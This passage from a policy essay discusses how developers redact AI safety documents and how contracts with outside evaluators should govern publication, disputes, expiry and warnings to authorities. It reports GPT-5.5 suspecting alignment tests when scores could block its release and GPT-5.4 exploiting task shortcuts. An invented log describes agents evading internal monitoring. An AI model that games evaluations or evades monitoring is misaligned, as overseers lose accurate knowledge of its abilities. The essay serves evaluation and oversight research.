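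Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, because developers would also learn from it early that trade secrecy has limits in AI. The procedure would probably have a greater practical effect. Without the procedure, each developer would decide for itself what the public needed to know, and Hattingh accepts that the limit might then make little difference to what companies redact.

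The draft procedure allows challenges only to trade-secret claims, so a developer that lost such a challenge could give a safety reason for the same redaction. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the details could speed up other AI developers, a reason that would fit either ground. The reviewer should therefore be able to question every ground, with help from security specialists when a company says disclosure would be dangerous.

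A federal liability bill proposed in 2025 would set a similar limit on redactions. According to Hattingh, it would give developers legal protection if they published certain information, and would let them redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

### Cost, leaks and compensation

Hattingh argues that the public-interest limit would place little burden on developers, because it would matter only if a developer concluded that a secret was indispensable to informing the public, that the developer could not make the point another way, and that no other ground justified redaction.

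Reviewing the redactions would cost the government more. Staff shortages have already kept drug regulators from publishing trial reports and rejection letters. But AI regulators would have less to review, because only a few companies are large frontier developers and their safety documents are much shorter than the reports on a drug. From January 2027 New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and the state could pay for reviewers the same way. Finding reviewers who understand the technology and do not work for a developer would be harder than paying for them.

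The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, since one state office could hold sensitive documents from every major developer. Even METR, which takes confidentiality seriously, accidentally exposed unpublished data on its own website. States could reduce the risk by sending reviewers to read the documents at the developer's offices. Illinois already lets developers require this of their auditors. The documents would also contain no model weights, so a leak could not give anyone a working copy of a model.

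California already has rules for similar material. Large developers regularly send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The exemption does not mention unredacted safety frameworks, because nobody has to submit them. A legislature that adopted Hattingh's procedure would need to extend the exemption to them, or a competitor might try to get the redacted text through a public records request.

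The last objection is that forcing a company to publish a trade secret could amount to taking its property. Under the Supreme Court's *Monsanto* decision, that depends partly on what the company had been led to expect. Hattingh worries that today's broad exemptions are creating an expectation of secrecy. A state could probably still tighten the terms for future documents, but waiting could strengthen a developer's challenge. Hattingh suggests that a state could also make disclosure a condition of some benefit, as the federal bill would, or offer compensation, though few states could afford to compensate developers for the most valuable AI secrets.

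### Letting an authority decide

Under Hattingh's procedure, a redaction would stand until the attorney general objected. Margoni and King propose a stricter system, which they call authority-mediated trade secrecy. The developer would have to substantiate its claim to secrecy. A public authority would then decide how much to disclose and would record its reasons so that others could review the decision. Disclosure would have to be as full as possible.

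The idea comes from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court held that a company cannot defeat a person's right of access just by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court must weigh the two interests in each case.

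Margoni and King apply this to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish. They think the Commission's template for the summary leaves too many choices to the developer, and suggest that the Act may already support review by an authority. No court seems to have accepted this argument for the AI Act yet. *Dun & Bradstreet* also depended on a person's right to information about a decision that affected them. Copyright holders have a comparable interest in knowing whether a developer trained on their work, but a researcher who wants to read a redacted safety report has a weaker claim.

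Having an authority rule on every redaction would also delay publication. While the AI Act was still a draft, Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, proposed access on demand, modelled on the regulation of medicines, so that an authority would have to rule only when someone asked for a document. The European Medicines Agency's experience with trial reports suggests this can work.

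Readers also need to know what to request. The state laws require developers to describe each redaction, which would help if the descriptions were specific enough. But those laws give readers no right to make such a request, and although the EU has an authority that could rule on one, it does not require developers to tell readers what they removed.

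## Drafting disclosure terms and checking them on an example

State laws in the US leave an evaluator's right to publish to its contract with the developer. Guidance on what that contract should contain is still new. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that members of an international network of government AI institutes considered it an open question what evaluators should share and how flexible their report templates should be. The procedure below draws on advice that government institutes, developers and evaluators have published, and its deadlines are suggestions.

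| Step | Choice to make | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce the engagement | What to publish when both sides sign | Rivals may learn that a new model is coming | The due date passes without a report or an explanation |
| 2. List the evidence | Which claim to test, and what that takes | Staff time, and perhaps a later release | The conclusion rests on company statements that nobody checked |
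| 3. Sort it by reader | What the public, a regulator and the evaluator may each see | Several versions to keep consistent | The public version points to a different conclusion from the full one |
| 4. Mark every redaction | Which grounds are acceptable | More work than deleting text | The same stock reason appears beside every gap |
| 5. Judge materiality | Who decides, and by what test | A warning may hint at the secret | Experts who later read the text doubt the conclusion |
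| 6. Settle disputes | Who reviews them, and what happens if time runs out | A fee, and one more person who knows the secrets | The deadline passes and the text stays hidden |
| 7. Set expiry dates | Which date or event ends each redaction | Someone has to keep track | The company has fixed a flaw but still hides its description |
| 8. Protect warnings | Which authorities the evaluator may tell, and when | Some warnings will be false alarms | Officials learn from the news about a danger the evaluator had found |

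### Announcing the work and listing the evidence

METR's public list of its model evaluations contains only published work, so it would not show that a company had blocked a report. Announcing an evaluation at the start would create a public record of it even if the report never appeared. OpenAI, for example, named its four outside assessors in November, before they had reported anything. The announcement should give the evaluator's name, the question and the due date, and both sides should promise to say publicly if either withdraws. If the model itself is secret, the announcement can refer to "a model in development".

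People may take such an announcement as a sign that someone is overseeing the developer. METR had to correct that impression in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, when it had no formal oversight arrangements with developers. The evaluators who tested GPT-4 before its release did not have access to the final version. It would help if the announcement also said what the evaluator will *not* check.

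The list of evidence should depend on the claim being assessed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, writes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. Confirming a claim may require the developer's own test results, while applying an independent method requires time with the model.

The list should also include the model's budget of tokens, the word fragments it processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the model's performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at 100 million. A contract that promised only "access to the model" could leave an evaluator with too small a budget to find a dangerous ability.

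The model's written reasoning can matter just as much. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison runs. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen the reassuring answers and missed the signs of suspicion.

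Evaluators of the same model do not always get the same evidence. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had access to the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not of GPT-5. OpenAI, however, writes that METR and Apollo have used full reasoning records in its evaluations since GPT-5. Souly and colleagues state in their summary that their access differed between the Anthropic models and GPT-5, so readers can allow for it.

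Investigating an incident takes more than testing a model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. Nobody can foresee every need, so the contract should let evaluators request further items in writing and publicly disclose when a request is refused.

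### Deciding who sees what

The fullest public advice on this is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which starts from as much openness as possible and then varies the detail by audience. Adapted to a contract, it gives three groups of readers:

- **The public** learns the purpose of the test, how it worked, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.
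- **A regulator** can also read dangerous details, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons or the messages that defeated a safeguard.
- **The evaluator** alone sees company material that others don't need, such as training methods, and keeps some of its own test questions secret.

The developer also needs detailed findings about its own model to repair it. But it should not get all the test questions, because a model trained on them would score well on the test without being any safer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

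Evaluators who withhold a dataset can still give readers more than a score. The Canadian institute suggests that they explain how they built and validated the questions, and perhaps include harmless made-up examples. It also wants them to report margins of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

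Readers also need to know how evaluators corrected their results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its staff reviewed the successful attempts, they found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that reports explain which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

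The guidance differs mainly on commercial secrets. The Canadian institute lists misuse, safety and the validity of the test as reasons to withhold details, and does not mention the developer's business interests. OpenAI makes its whole list of reportable details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception broad enough to cover any item on it. Developers are unlikely to sign a contract with no protection for their trade secrets, so a workable compromise is to name a few things that always stay public: the claim under test, the model version, the evaluator's access and the evaluator's conclusion. The main reasoning should also be public so readers can check all of it, which readers of Florida's voting machine review could not do.

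### Redactions, disputes and expiry dates

The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security and public safety. A contract can adopt these grounds, which are close to those in the state laws. The company should choose a ground for each redacted passage and explain in a sentence what harm publishing it would do. Paraphrases also need to be marked.

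Both leading developers have endorsed editorial freedom in general terms, but both keep some control over reports. Reuters quotes a September statement by Amodei that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports, but it removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts.

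A single deleted figure can matter more than ten deleted pages, so evaluators should be free to mention small cuts too. Anthropic's worry about inexperienced evaluators is reasonable, but the company can deal with it without having the final say, by correcting errors before publication and attaching a reply if the evaluator disagrees.

The evaluator should decide which redactions are material. METR opened its spring report on four companies with a "redaction summary statement", in which it said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR called this a subjective judgement. It would be less subjective under a written test that counts a redaction as material if seeing the missing passage would noticeably raise or lower a careful reader's confidence in the conclusion.

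The word "material" can mislead if it isn't defined. In a footnote to its review of OpenAI's safety testing of the gpt-oss models, METR (2025) disclosed "one material edit". METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to a recommendation. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company considers drafts confidential. METR wrote that its conclusions had not changed. By the test above, the edit was probably not material, but readers still benefit from knowing about it.

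When the company and the evaluator sign their agreement, before either knows the findings, they should choose a reviewer to settle disagreements about redactions. This could be a retired judge with a technical adviser. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and such a body could also appoint reviewers. The company might get ten working days to propose redactions, the evaluator five to object and the reviewer ten to rule.

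The contract must also specify what happens if the company misses its deadline or the reviewer does not rule in time. Keeping the text hidden would reward the company for delay, but publishing it automatically could release instructions for an attack because of one late email. The safest rule is probably to publish disputed commercial material once the deadline passes, and to withhold personal data and dangerous details until the reviewer has ruled.

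Each accepted redaction then needs a time limit or a review date. A redaction covering a software flaw could end 30 days after the evaluator confirms the repair. One protecting a trade secret could last for a fixed term that the company may ask to renew. Instructions for making a weapon may need to stay secret indefinitely, but someone should still check every few years that the redaction covers nothing else. The evaluator may also have to revise its own report. In March, METR promised to update its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report if changes to the public version materially affected its opinion. A contract should guarantee the access an evaluator needs to keep such a promise.

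### Warning the authorities

Some findings are too urgent to delay for redaction. The contract should state that nothing in it stops the evaluator from reporting a serious danger to a named authority, with the unredacted evidence and without asking the company first. In Europe, this authority could be the European Commission's AI Office. In the United States, the contract may have to name an agency that has no legal duty to act.

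A low threshold for warnings would produce false alarms and make developers reluctant to share information, while requiring certainty would prevent nearly all warnings, so a plausible middle course is "reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is likely without prompt action." In most cases the evaluator should also tell the company, which can usually act fastest. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have direct contact with the company's board and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing funding over unwelcome findings.

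These clauses can't stop an evaluator from caring about being invited back, because no contract for a single evaluation can guarantee future access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this objection to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. He also argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A contract could close those three gaps by requiring evaluators to disclose such ties and to wait before taking a job with the developer.

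### An invented example with 100 developers

This example shows the effect of these terms using invented numbers, which are not evidence about real developers. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a serious safety problem. A well-informed evaluator reports the problem at 80 percent of these developers and wrongly reports one at 5 percent of the others.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
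|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable report | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Favourable report | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before any report, the chance that a given developer has a problem is 20 percent. A favourable report lowers it to 5 percent (4 ÷ 80), and an unfavourable one raises it to 80 percent (16 ÷ 20).

Now suppose poor access halves detection to 40 percent. The evaluator finds only 8 of the 20 problems, so 12 developers with a problem get a favourable report, along with the same 76 sound ones. The chance of a problem after a favourable report is then 12 ÷ 88, or about 14 percent. The report may look no different to a reader, so evaluators should state what access they had.

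In the next case, evaluators have good access again, but developers veto every unfavourable report. The 20 developers with unfavourable reports are then silent, and 16 of them have a problem. If the public knows that all 100 evaluations took place, it can infer that a silent developer has an 80 percent chance of having a problem, the same as if the report had been published. The veto cannot make the developer look safe, but it still hides what is wrong.

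Secret engagements change this. Suppose that only half the developers undergo an evaluation, and nobody outside knows which half.

| Silent developers | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated, then vetoed the report | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Never evaluated | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The chance for a silent developer is now 18 ÷ 60, or 30 percent, not much above the 20 percent that people would have assumed anyway. People can't tell the ten developers with something to hide from the 50 that never had an evaluation. Announcing each evaluation would separate the two groups without revealing any trade secrets.

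The calculation assumes that:

- the public knows all these rates;
- chance decides which developers undergo an evaluation;
- companies publish every favourable report promptly; and
- evaluators write what they believe.

If developers that suspected a problem avoided evaluation, the chance that a silent developer had a problem would be higher than 30 percent. Late reports would lower the chance. If one in ten favourable reports in the announced case were merely late, 8 more developers would be silent, and on average 0.4 of them would have a problem. The chance would fall to 16.4 ÷ 28, or about 59 percent. Companies with bad reports could then plausibly blame a delay, unless the publication date were fixed.

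The most doubtful assumption is that evaluators write what they believe. If fear of a veto led the evaluator to make half of its unfavourable reports favourable, 12 of 90 favourable reports (13 percent) would be about developers with a problem. That is almost as bad as halving the evaluator's ability to detect problems.

### A sample redaction log

The log below is also invented. Quillmere, a developer, has let an evaluator test whether its AI agents can get past the company's internal monitoring. Each entry gives the subject of a redaction without revealing its content. Rejected claims stay on the list so that readers can see how often the company asked for too much.

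**Published:** 1 March 2027, with the report.

**Evaluator's summary statement:** Entry 2 hides information important to our conclusions, which we describe in general terms. No other remaining redaction does.

| Entry | Subject of the passage | Company's ground and reason | Material? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Section 2, one paragraph | How Quillmere filters its training data | Trade secret: rivals could copy the method | No. Our tests did not depend on it | Accepted until 1 March 2029 |
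| 2. Section 3, one figure | Computing power used to train the model | Trade secret: rivals could work out what the training cost | Yes. It supports our finding that the model is only slightly more capable than the last one | Accepted until 1 March 2028. The report says "less than 1.5 times the previous model's" |
| 3. Section 4, two pages | Messages that got past the monitoring | Security: attackers could reuse them | No. The report says that 9 of 40 attempts succeeded | Accepted until 30 days after we confirm a repair. The reviewer will look again on 1 September 2027 |
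| 4. Section 4, one sentence | A flaw in the login to the monitoring records | Security: intruders could exploit it | No. Our agents never used it | **Rejected.** Quillmere had repaired the flaw in January. Text restored |
| 5. Section 5, one sentence | How many known incidents the monitoring missed last quarter | Trade secret: "commercially sensitive" | Yes. It contradicts the company's claim that its monitoring is reliable | **Rejected** by the reviewer after six working days. Quillmere could not explain how a rival would use the number. Text restored |
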